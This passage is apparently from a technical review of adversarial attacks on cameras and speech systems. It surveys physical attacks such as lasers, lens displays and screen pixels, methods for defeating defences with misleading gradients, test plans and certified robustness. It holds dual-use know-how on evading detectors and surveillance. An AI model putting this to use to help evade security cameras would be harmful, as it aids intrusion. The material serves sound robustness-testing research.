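An attacker can also interfere with light before it reaches the sensor. The studies below show that this is possible in principle, but none tested face detection in a webcam or phone.

**Projected light.** An attacker can project a pattern onto a face or an object and change it at any moment. Ma and colleagues list studies that used projected patterns against face recognition systems, and others that used infrared lights in a hat or glasses. Many cameras register infrared light, but people can't see it. Ma and colleagues warn that the strong light used in these attacks may harm people's eyes.

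A person could try to hide by putting a pattern in front of the camera's lens. Earlier researchers stuck transparent stickers on the lens. In *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, Han, Chan and colleagues (2023) instead used a small transparent display, so that the pattern could change with the scene. The display is too close to the lens to be in focus, so they had to account for the blur when computing the pattern. They tested the method on traffic signs. A laptop's owner would probably notice the display.

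**Lasers.** Most digital cameras read their sensor row by row. A laser that flickers in step with this reading affects only some of the rows and leaves a coloured stripe across the picture. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used such a stripe to trigger a printed patch that is otherwise harmless. The attack succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average at 50 metres, but it was designed for the cameras in self-driving cars. Webcams and phones often read their sensors the same way, so the stripe should appear there too if the attacker can keep the beam on a much smaller lens.

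**Pixels over the camera.** Some phones hide the front camera under a partly transparent area of the screen. In *Screen Perturbation*, Ye, Lan and colleagues (2023) lit a few pixels in that area, which added faint patches of colour to the camera's picture. A single pixel cut the average accuracy of two face recognition models from 91% to 1.8%, and several pixels cut it to 0.25%. These figures come partly from simulated pictures. Like DiPA's, they concern recognition, so the face may still have been easy to detect. The threat is unusual because the attacking app doesn't need access to the camera, only the ability to draw on the screen, which Android gives any app.

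### Evading cameras and protecting privacy

Ma and colleagues note that the same patch can help a burglar avoid a security camera or a shopper avoid having their face collected without consent. In their test, hiding the face also stopped the surveillance camera from measuring the person's temperature, which was the camera's main purpose during the pandemic. Ye and colleagues describe their method as both an attack and a defence, since a user could switch on the extra pixels in case somebody has secretly taken control of the phone's camera.

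For someone trying to avoid a camera, the main weakness of these patches is that people can see them. A guard watching the screen would notice two patterned squares on a face. Ma and colleagues worked the pattern into a decorated medical mask, which performed only slightly less well against one detector. The mask would attract less attention, but they did not test whether people noticed it.

With auto-framing, the person with the most reason to hide may be someone who walks behind a colleague during a video call and doesn't want the camera to widen its view. The patches could hide that person at close range, but few people would wear them around the house or office. A setting that limits the framing to one person would be more practical.

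The protection is also temporary. A patch stops a particular detector from finding the face, but the camera still records the face. The owner of the recording can look at it, or run a newer detector on it years later, when the wearer can no longer change the patch.

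## How should a device be tested for adversarial robustness?

Testers can attack a device at several points, from the model file alone to the finished product in a room. Attacks on the model file are the strongest because the tester has all the weights, but they leave out the microphone, the lens and the processing around the model. Attacks in a room include all of these but are slower and usually much weaker, so a device that has passed only the room test may have passed because the attack was poor.

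| Stage | What the tester does | Meaning of a failure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural corruptions | Adds ordinary noise, echo, blur or dim light | The device fails without an attacker | All deliberate attacks |
| White-box attack on files | Computes perturbations from the weights | A harmful perturbation exists | Better attacks on the same model |
| Transfer attack | Computes perturbations on other models | An attacker doesn't need the weights | Other source models and methods |
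| Query attack | Changes the input by trial and error | Watching the output is enough | Longer or better searches |
| Playback or print | Plays the sound or wears the pattern in a room | The attack works on the product | Other rooms, loudspeakers and patterns |

### Ordinary noise first

Tests with natural corruptions provide the baseline, since without them a tester can't tell whether errors come from an attack or from ordinary background noise and echo. These tests work best in steps of increasing severity. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) uses noise at 20, 10, 5 and 0 dB below the speech, and three ranges of echo, which take between 0.2 and 1.3 seconds to fade by 60 dB. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) sets ordinary noise and adversarial perturbations to the same levels, so any difference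 in the results comes from the kind of noise, not its loudness.

Good results at this stage don't predict good results under attack. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested speech recognisers in 114 scenarios. OpenAI's large Whisper model coped best with ordinary corruptions in English, and the large version of Wav2Vec 2.0 did much worse. But perturbations computed separately for each recording raised Whisper's word error rate (WER) by 54 percentage points and Wav2Vec's by 31. Universal perturbations raised Whisper's by 6 points and Wav2Vec's by 17. A manufacturer could therefore make either model look safer by choosing which test to report.

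### When a failed attack is no evidence

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attacker's program couldn't find a change that works. The denoiser Full-SubNet+ resisted attack better than the other denoisers mainly because its gradients became unusable. Schwarzer and colleagues report that the gradients often grew to $10^{30}$ or more. Gradients this large can arise when a network passes information through many steps in a row. If each step doubles the effect of a small change, 100 steps multiply it by $2^{100}$, which is about $10^{30}$. Such a gradient suggests that the model is extremely sensitive to tiny changes, which is nearly the opposite of robustness, but it doesn't give the attacker's program a usable direction for changing the input.

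Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this kind of problem was common. They examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR conference, and seven depended on gradients that misled the attacker. With better attacks, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Four of the classifiers fell to 0% accuracy. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues had proposed it, which doesn't depend on misleading gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

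The study describes three causes, each with its own remedy:

- **Missing or wrong gradients.** These often come from a step that has no useful slope, such as rounding. The attacker runs the step normally but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.
- **Random gradients.** The defence adds randomness, so the gradient from a single run is unreliable. The attacker averages over many runs, as in expectation over transformation (EOT).
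- **Exploding or vanishing gradients.** These come from very long chains of computation. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the whole chain.

Rounding shows how the smooth approximation works. Suppose a camera rounds brightness to whole numbers before its detector runs. Raising a pixel from 120.2 to 120.3 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent stands still. Raising it to 120.6 does change the detector's input, from 120 to 121. If $g$ is the rounding and $f$ the detector, $g(x)$ is always close to $x$, so the attacker can treat the slope of $g$ as 1 and use

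$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but usually good enough over many steps. Athalye and colleagues note that the same method can give a more useful gradient even where a correct one exists, so it would be worth trying on Full-SubNet+.

They also list five warning signs that gradients are misleading the attack:

1. An attack with a single step does better than one with many.
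2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation's size still fails sometimes.
4. Random guessing finds failures that the gradient attack missed.
5. A looser limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

The third sign appears in Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann's attack on a diffusion denoiser. Even with no limit on the perturbation, the denoiser's output had a word error rate of 0.47 against the attacker's target sentence. With no limit, an attacker could simply replace the original recording with the target sentence, and a working denoiser would pass it through almost unchanged. Because the attack did not find this easy solution, the model is probably less robust than the results at stricter limits suggest.

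A model that shows none of the five signs may still be vulnerable. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test, although some defences with misleading gradients don't match it. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

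### Attack the defence too

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to defeat. Schwarzer and colleagues tried the simplest defence for a denoiser, adding random noise to the attacked recording. It restored some intelligibility, but only when the noise was loud enough to harm normal performance. This result overstates the protection, because the attacker in the test didn't know about the noise. An adaptive attacker would add fresh noise at every step of the optimisation and look for a perturbation that still works. Carlini and Wagner did this for a speech recogniser, though it required a louder perturbation.

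The broadest recent comparison for cameras is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They tested 11 defences against 13 kinds of patch attack on 11 detectors that look for people, and published the 94,000 test images. They mainly measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. Without a defence, patches meant to hide people reduced the score to 31 on average. The best defence, NutNet, raised the average to 77, but its worst-case score was 56. Another, Zmask, averaged 57 and fell to 6 in its worst case. The worst case is more relevant than the average because an attacker can choose the patch.

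These scores come from patches computed for the detectors without taking the defences into account. In separate tests, adaptive attacks substantially bypassed the defences, although defences with complex or random models held up relatively well. Speed also matters, since PAD, one of the best defences, took about 30 seconds per picture, which is too slow for a video call.

### Attacks without the weights

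A tester needs only another model to create a transfer attack, but a failed attack is weak evidence that the device is robust. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that images altered to fool the detector YOLOv8x also fooled three others in 74 to 84% of cases. An older method, DAG, had a 16% success rate in the same comparison. A tester who had tried only DAG might have concluded that attacks rarely transfer.

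In a query attack, the tester makes a small random change to the input, keeps it if the output gets worse, and repeats this many times. The attack needs no gradients, so it is also a good check on a white-box attack that failed. It is slow on a finished product. A search of 1,000 queries with ten-second clips takes almost three hours for a single recording. The device may also respond differently when the same sound is repeated.

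### Cropping and resizing

Preprocessing can make an attack on a model look much weaker than it is. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations for a face recogniser whose weights they had. The system cropped each picture with a face detector and resized the crop before passing it to the recogniser. Nearly every attack worked when the attacker used the same detector as the system, but the success rate fell to as little as 22% when the detectors differed, even though the recogniser was the same. The detectors cropped slightly different areas, so the perturbation no longer lined up with the recogniser's input.

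Optimising attacks with several detectors and resizing methods recovered much of the lost success rate. For the LowKey attack, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% against what had been the most difficult detector.

The resizing method mostly made little difference, but an attack called MIM largely failed when Croft and colleagues computed it through nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels instead of blending them. It failed even when the recognition system resized pictures in the same way. LowKey worked well under these conditions, so a tester who had used only MIM would have wrongly concluded that the system was robust.

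These results concern recognition, not framing. But an auto-framing camera also shrinks its picture before it looks for faces, so a tester should include the shrinking in the attack and vary it.

### Measures for speech

The change in short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) from input to output, which Schwarzer and colleagues used, is a suitable measure for a denoiser. If the input scores 0.85 and the output 0.89, the denoiser has raised STOI by 0.04. If an attack reduces the output to 0.30, the change is −0.55. A tester should report the change both with and without the attack, since a denoiser that already does badly without one has less room to get worse.

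For a recogniser, Shah and colleagues subtract the word error rate (WER) on clean speech from the WER on altered speech. This difference can mislead if it is reported without the WERs themselves. *TransferBreaker* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune speech recognisers so that perturbations made for other models don't work on them. With background chatter 15 dB below the speech, the WER of one Whisper model trained this way rose by only 1.2 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the ordinary version. But the fine-tuned model made more errors on clean speech, so its WER in the chatter was still slightly higher, at 13.2% compared with 12.9%.

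Many developers also use neural networks that rate speech quality without a clean recording for comparison, and an attacker can fool these too. Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022), in *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples*, attacked DNSMOS, which rates the speech, the background noise and the overall quality from 1 to 5. In their example, a perturbation with a peak 36 dB below that of the recording lowered all three scores from about 4 to about 1. They also played 30 pairs of clips to 35 people. In 21 pairs, one clip had a perturbation, and in the other 9 the clips were identical. For every pair, at least 25 of the 35 people thought the clips were the same.

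Lin and colleagues then retrained DNSMOS on such perturbations, which cut the average error in its scores by more than half. However, they computed the test perturbations for the original network. An adaptive attacker would compute new ones for the retrained network, so we don't know how much protection the retraining gives.

In a robustness test, a quality score that stays high for ruined speech is more dangerous than one that drops for intact speech, because it hides successful attacks. In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) produced badly degraded speech that still scored highly on UTMOS, a popular quality model. They judged the damage by ear and with PESQ, an older, non-neural measure that compares the recording with the original. The reverse attack, lowering the score without harming the speech, was much harder. In the most successful version, the UTMOS score was 1.4 out of 5, while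 14 listeners rated the speech 3.1, compared with 4.5 for the originals.

In the same listening test, PESQ had a correlation of 0.90 with the listeners across clips. Huang and Toda conclude that UTMOS remains usable for evaluation but is unreliable when a system has been optimised against it. An attack on a denoiser doesn't normally optimise against UTMOS, so learned scores can serve as a secondary check. The main evidence should come from STOI or PESQ and from people who write down what they hear.

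### Measures for a camera

A test of auto-framing should count misplaced boxes as well as missed people, because a box in the wrong place can do more harm than no box. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) separate these errors in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. They placed a computed patch on a person in each picture and counted the attack as successful if no reported box overlapped the person's true position by at least half. They tested 11 models, including ordinary detectors and small vision-language models, which take a written request such as "find the person" and reply with coordinates.

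Any square covering a person's chest can disturb a detector, so the team also ran every model on the same pictures with a plain grey square and counted only the pictures in which the model still found the person. If a detector finds 90 of 100 people with grey squares, and the computed patch makes it miss 45 of those 90, the patch's success rate is 50%.

The table shows five of the models. The everyday photographs resemble those used to compute the patches, while the street scenes come from a self-driving car's cameras. All figures are percentages, and small differences in the sums come from rounding.

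| Model | Everyday: attack success | No box | Wrong place | Street: attack success | No box | Wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3 | 72.8 | 5.5 | 86.1 | 81.5 | 4.6 |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 15.6 | 2.5 | 25.3 | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 63.6 | 49.4 | 14.2 | 62.1 | 8.8 | 53.3 |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 56.7 | 1.0 | 35.4 | 4.6 | 30.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 9.6 |

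For Grounding DINO Tiny, the success rate barely changed between the two sets, but the typical error changed from a missing box to a misplaced one. A camera that loses a person can switch to the wide view, but a misplaced box gives the framing software no sign of an error. Testers therefore have to record the kind of error and use pictures that resemble the camera's real surroundings.

Liang and colleagues added the patches to image files rather than printing them. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and filmed them with an iPhone 16 Pro at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five light levels and from many angles. The patches became less effective with distance and in brighter light. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, as it is for most people in a video call.

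Testers usually can't see the detector's bounding boxes on a finished product, so they have to measure the picture instead. Numbered marks along the back wall would show where the crop begins and ends. Three measures would cover most of what users notice: how far the attack moves the crop, how many seconds the picture shows the wrong person or nobody, and how long the camera takes to recover.

### How many trials are enough

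Suppose an attack fails in all of $n$ independent trials. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials, all without success | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
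| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Twenty failed attacks can't rule out an attack that works one time in eight. Showing with 95% confidence that the success rate is under 1% takes 299 trials if none succeeds, or 473 if one does. Published tests are often far too small for this. In the umbrella study, none of the ten flights with the DJI Mini 4 Pro ended within half a metre, but the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

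The trials have to be independent. Ten seconds of video contain 300 frames, but these aren't independent trials, because a patch that fails in one frame will probably fail in the next. Repeated trials with the same person are also correlated, though less strongly. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 30 people, ten trials each and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 trials count as about 107 independent trials. If the attack fails in all of them, the upper limit on its success rate is 2.8% instead of 1%.

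More trials can't make up for a weak attack. The 1% applies only to one method under the conditions of the test, and a better method might succeed every time. Liang and colleagues' everyday test used 331 pictures, but its main results rest on one patch per model, and a different random starting point might have produced a stronger patch. So it is usually better to improve the attack before running more trials.

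### A test plan for one conference camera

For example, a manufacturer might make a meeting-room camera with a built-in microphone, a neural speech denoiser and auto-framing. It has the model files for both the denoiser and the auto-framing. It wants to claim that hidden noise garbles fewer than 1% of recordings played in the room, and that a printed patch disrupts the framing for fewer than 5% of people wearing it.

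The tester first writes down what counts as a success for the attacker. For sound, success could mean that the output's STOI falls by at least 0.3 compared with the same recording without the attack. For video, it could mean that the wearer's face is missing or cut off for more than two seconds. Both limits are judgement calls, but fixing them in advance prevents anyone from choosing them after seeing the results to make the product look better.

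| Step | Sound | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 60 recordings at four noise levels and three amounts of echo | 20 people at 3, 6 and 9 metres in dim and bright light, with and without a plain grey square |
| 2. White-box attack on files | 299 recordings of different speakers, with noise 12 dB below the masking threshold | Patches from ten random starts, each on 299 pictures of different people |
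| 3. Check of the attack | Remove the loudness limit, try random search, replace any step with a bad gradient | Remove the size limit, vary the cropping and resizing, include any patch filter |
| 4. Attack without the weights | Perturbations from three open denoisers, plus 1,000 queries on each of 20 recordings | Patches from several open detectors |
| 5. Room | 299 perturbed recordings through a loudspeaker, and the same number with ordinary noise at equal loudness | 59 people who each wear the best printed patch once, then the grey square |

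If each sound attack takes an hour on one graphics processor, as in Schwarzer and colleagues' experiments, step 2 takes 299 hours, or about twelve and a half days. Eight processors would finish in under two days. For step 5, the tester must recompute the perturbations using the room's measured echo. Playing the 299 clips takes about two and a half hours, at 30 seconds each including pauses. Listeners then transcribe a random sample of the outputs to confirm that a low STOI means lost words.

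Suppose the sound attack works on 280 of the 299 files in step 2 but on two of the 299 recordings in the room. The true success rate in the room could be as high as 2.1%, so the manufacturer can't claim a success rate below 1%. The manufacturer also knows that the denoiser itself is easy to attack and that the room provides most of the protection. An attacker with a better loudspeaker position or direct access to the audio might avoid that protection. If the patch fails for all 59 wearers, the claim of under 5% holds for that patch in that room. If a firmware update replaces either network, the old perturbations are obsolete and the tester has to start again from step 1.

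## What can be proved about a model's resistance to perturbations?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size changes a model's output beyond a stated limit, whatever method the attacker uses. A failed attack gives no such guarantee, because a better one might succeed. Researchers can compute useful certificates for image classifiers, but only weak ones for object detectors and speech systems. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published certificate for a speech denoiser.

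### What a certificate states

A typical certificate for a classifier guarantees that no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below 0.02 changes the model's answer for a particular recording. That answer can still be wrong, because a model that misclassifies the original recording will give the same wrong answer for any perturbed version within that bound. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given size.

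In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) distinguish exact methods from conservative ones. An exact method determines whether a harmful perturbation exists. A conservative method either proves that none exists or is inconclusive, and it may be inconclusive even when the model is safe. Exact methods become too slow as networks grow, so the methods below are all conservative.

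### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new one, $g$, that has a certificate. It makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each and takes the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel or audio sample. Suppose $f$ outputs "yes" for a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$, and we want to know how many outputs this can change.

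Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with every "yes" on one side. Only the part of the noise that points along $\delta$ then matters, and this is a single normally distributed number. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse function. For a share $p$ of the copies to lie on the "yes" side, the boundary must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from $x$. After the attack, the share of "yes" answers is still at least

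$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as

$$\|\delta\| < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

If 84% of the copies agree, the guaranteed radius $R$ is about $\sigma$. If 99% agree, it is $2.33\sigma$. The proof assumes nothing about how the network works, so it applies to networks of any size. No larger radius can be guaranteed if $p$ is all we know about the model. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gets a larger radius by also using a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

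In practice, we have to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies. Even if 1,000 copies all agree, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about $2.5\sigma$. A radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 100,000 copies.

The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

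| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These radii are small. A perturbation of norm 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels, changes each value by only a third of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255.

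Certifying one picture took 110 seconds with 100,000 noisy copies. Getting an answer without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program declined to answer for 12% of ordinary pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the program decline more often with a perturbation just inside the certified radius. The classifier also has to work well on noisy inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. Smoothing tends to perform poorly with ordinary classifiers because they lack this ability, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025).

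### Five seconds of speech

Take five seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second, with a root-mean-square level of 0.05 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. Its norm is

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{80{,}000} = 14.1$$

A perturbation 30 dB quieter has a norm of 0.45. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.01$ adds hiss 14 dB below the speech. If 99% of the noisy copies give the same answer, the certified radius is

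$$0.01 \times 2.33 = 0.023$$

This covers only perturbations at least 56 dB quieter than the speech. To certify a radius of 0.45 with the same agreement, $\sigma$ would have to be 0.19, which makes the noise about 12 dB louder than the speech. We can't expect any recogniser to give the same answer 99% of the time in such noise. Using 100,000 copies that all agree would barely help, since the noise would still have to be 7 dB louder than the speech.

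Longer recordings make the problem worse because the perturbation's norm grows with the square root of the number of samples, while the certified radius doesn't grow with length. Larger pictures have the same problem, but Cohen and colleagues point out that they can tolerate more noise per pixel before their content disappears. Extra seconds of speech mostly contain new words, so they don't make the earlier words easier to recognise. A one-second wake word is easier to certify, but certifying a perturbation 30 dB below the speech would still require noise about 5 dB louder than the speech.

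### Smoothing a speech recogniser

A speech recogniser adds another difficulty because it outputs whole sentences, which rarely match across noisy copies of a recording. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 copies with noise 15 dB below the speech typically produced 100 different transcriptions. They therefore used ROVER, an older program that aligns transcriptions and votes on each word separately. In most experiments, they used 16 copies.

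They tested this on DeepSpeech2 with a targeted attack that searches for the quietest perturbation that succeeds. The attacker knew about the defence and averaged the gradient over 16 random draws at each step. In the table, "retrained" means they had trained the recogniser further on noisy speech. The other smoothed versions used a classical noise filter instead.

| Version | Word error rate without an attack | Level of the perturbation needed |
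|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8% | 27 dB below the speech |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB below |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.01$, retrained | 11% | 14 dB below |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.02$, retrained | 14% | 8 dB below |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.01$, with filter | 17% | 10 dB below |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.02$, with filter | 31% | 5 dB below |

Smoothing forced the attacker to use noise that people would clearly hear, but this was a test on 100 recordings and proves nothing about other attacks. Olivier and Raj also proved that if the recogniser's word error rate (WER) on noisy copies is below some limit with probability $p$, it stays below that limit more than half the time for every perturbation smaller than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. They report no results for this certificate, because each recording would need thousands of runs.

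In the five-second example with $\sigma = 0.01$, the attack needed a perturbation 14 dB below the speech, while the formula guarantees safety only for perturbations at least 56 dB below it. A perturbation between these levels may well be harmless, but the formula can't prove it.

### Median smoothing for box corners

An auto-framing camera uses numbers, such as the position of a face, rather than a class. Averaging these numbers over the noisy copies gives a poor guarantee, because a few extreme values can move the average a long way. If the average position of a box edge is at the center of a 1,920-pixel-wide picture, the best general guarantee for a perturbation of norm $\sigma$ is that the average stays between pixels 305 and 1,615.

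*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the median instead. The guarantee follows from the one for classifiers if we classify each copy by whether the edge is to the left of pixel $y$. Let $y$ be the 84th percentile of the edge positions, so that 84% of the copies have the edge to the left of $y$. The certified radius is then $\sigma$. For any smaller perturbation, more than half the copies still have the edge to the left of $y$, so the median is there too. By the same argument, the median stays to the right of the 16th percentile.

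For example, suppose the 16th percentile of the left edge is at pixel 400, the median at 410 and the 84th percentile at 425. No perturbation smaller than $\sigma$ can move the median outside the range from 400 to 425. In general, a perturbation of norm $\epsilon$ keeps the median between the percentiles

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

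This is harder with a detector, which outputs a varying number of boxes in no fixed order, so the program has to match the boxes in one noisy copy to those in another. Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by type and location and sort them within each group. They also run an image denoiser before the detector, which turned out to be essential.

The results are still weak. The detector YOLOv3 had an average precision of 48.7 out of 100 without smoothing and about 32 with it. The smoothed detector's certified average precision was only 4.2, for perturbations with a norm below 0.36. An attack on it reduced the share of objects it found by just 1.1%, so its true robustness may be much higher than the certified figure. This is weak evidence, though, because the attack took only 20 steps and averaged over five random draws.

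An auto-framing camera could avoid the matching problem by smoothing the final crop instead of the boxes. Every noisy copy of the picture produces exactly one crop, so median smoothing could certify each of the crop's four edges. This would also cover errors in deciding whom to include. If the crop depends on earlier frames, though, the perturbation's norm has to include the changes to all of those frames.

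Trackers have even less protection. Xie and colleagues, who attacked drones with patterned umbrellas, knew of no certified defence for single-object trackers.

### Why a whole waveform is harder

A speech denoiser's output for five seconds of sound is 80,000 numbers. Median smoothing could certify a range for each number, but the ranges wouldn't guarantee that the speech is intelligible. If every sample can move by 0.05 and the speech has a level of 0.05, the allowed outputs include some in which most of the speech is missing. Much narrower ranges would be useful, but to get them, the denoiser would have to produce almost identical waveforms from the noisy copies of the input.

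Taking a separate median for each sample could also damage the sound, since the result may not match any waveform that the denoiser produced. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) lists center smoothing among the certificates for structured outputs. This method treats the output as a whole. It chooses an output close to at least half of the others and limits how far an attack can move it. The designer has to choose a measure of distance that reflects what listeners hear.

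Another option is to certify a score. Suppose the device adds fresh noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ to the microphone signal and runs its denoiser once. In the laboratory, a tester repeats this thousands of times with one recording and finds that short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) is at least 0.8 in 99% of runs. For any perturbation with a norm up to 0.01, it must then be at least 0.8 in

$$\Phi(2.33 - 1) = 91\%$$

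of runs. This is the same reasoning that Olivier and Raj apply to the word error rate. The device itself would need only one run of the denoiser, so the method could work on a headset. But STOI requires the clean speech for comparison, so the guarantee covers only the recordings in the test. A perturbation with a norm of 0.01 is also 63 dB quieter than the speech in the example, far below the levels that attackers have used.

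### Interval bounds for small networks

Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each input can take, for instance "every sample may change by at most 0.001", and calculates the range of every number inside the network, layer by layer. It needs no random noise. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes the method for image classifiers.

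Consider one unit that computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$, where $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest result combines the smallest $x_1$ with the largest $x_2$, and the largest result does the reverse:

$$2(0.4) - 3(0.3) + 1 = 0.9, \qquad 2(0.6) - 3(0.1) + 1 = 1.9$$

The next layer starts from the range 0.9 to 1.9. At the end, the program compares the lowest possible score for the correct answer with the highest possible score for every other answer. If the score for "wake word" is at least 2.1 and the score for "other sound" is at most 1.8, no allowed perturbation can change the decision. According to *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), the whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

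Interval bounds become too wide because the method does not track how values depend on each other. If two units both copy an input between 0.4 and 0.6 and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but interval bounds give a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate over many layers, so the final ranges for a large network are usually too wide to prove anything. Designers can reduce the problem by training the network to keep its ranges narrow, as *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) describes.

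A keyword spotter, the small network that listens for a wake word, is a more suitable target for interval bounds than a denoiser such as Demucs. It processes about a second of sound and chooses between a few answers. A phone or earbud could run the trained network with no extra computation. However, the bounds also have to cover the spectrogram calculation, where a small change in a nearly silent cell can change its logarithm a great deal. The works cited here apply interval bounds to images and text, so they don't show how much accuracy a keyword spotter would lose.

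Interval bounds might also suit a small neural controller for active noise cancellation (ANC), such as the one with 28,570 parameters that Bai and colleagues simulated. The bounds would give an upper limit on how loud the anti-noise could become, but they wouldn't guarantee that it had the right phase.

### Masking out a patch

A printed patch can change a small area of the picture by any amount, so a guarantee that only covers changes with a small norm is unsuitable. If a patch of 100 by 100 pixels changes every colour value by 0.5, the norm of the change is about 87, or 240 times the norm that median smoothing certified for YOLOv3. Certified patch defences instead assume a maximum patch area and cover parts of the picture until the patch must be hidden.

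Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, do this for image classifiers. The program moves a square mask across the picture in steps and classifies each masked version. The mask has to be larger than the patch, because the patch could otherwise lie across the gap between two positions. For a patch $p$ pixels wide and steps of $s$ pixels, the mask needs a width of

$$m = p + s - 1$$

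A patch that covers 2% of a 224-by-224 picture is about 32 pixels wide. If the mask moves in steps of 33 pixels, it must be 64 pixels wide, and 36 positions cover the picture.

If all 36 answers agree, the program accepts that answer. If they don't, it takes each masked version that disagrees with the majority and adds a second mask in each of the 36 positions in turn. When the first mask covers the patch, the second doesn't change the answer, so all the answers agree and the program returns that answer. When the first mask doesn't cover the patch, one of the second masks will cover it and reveal the correct answer, so the answers disagree and the program rejects that version. If no version passes, the program returns the majority answer.

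PatchCleanser's proof holds for a picture if the classifier labels it correctly under every combination of two masks, which a tester can check on the unattacked picture. On ImageNet, 62.1% of the pictures met this condition, so no single square patch covering up to 2% of the picture can cause an error on them. Accuracy without a patch was 83.9%. Certified accuracy is measured on a labelled test set, and a camera can't tell whether the condition holds for a picture it has just taken because it doesn't have the correct label. Four years later, *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still called PatchCleanser the best certified defence for pictures with a single label. *PatchDEMUX* extends the method to classifiers that list several objects in a picture, but these don't report where each object is.

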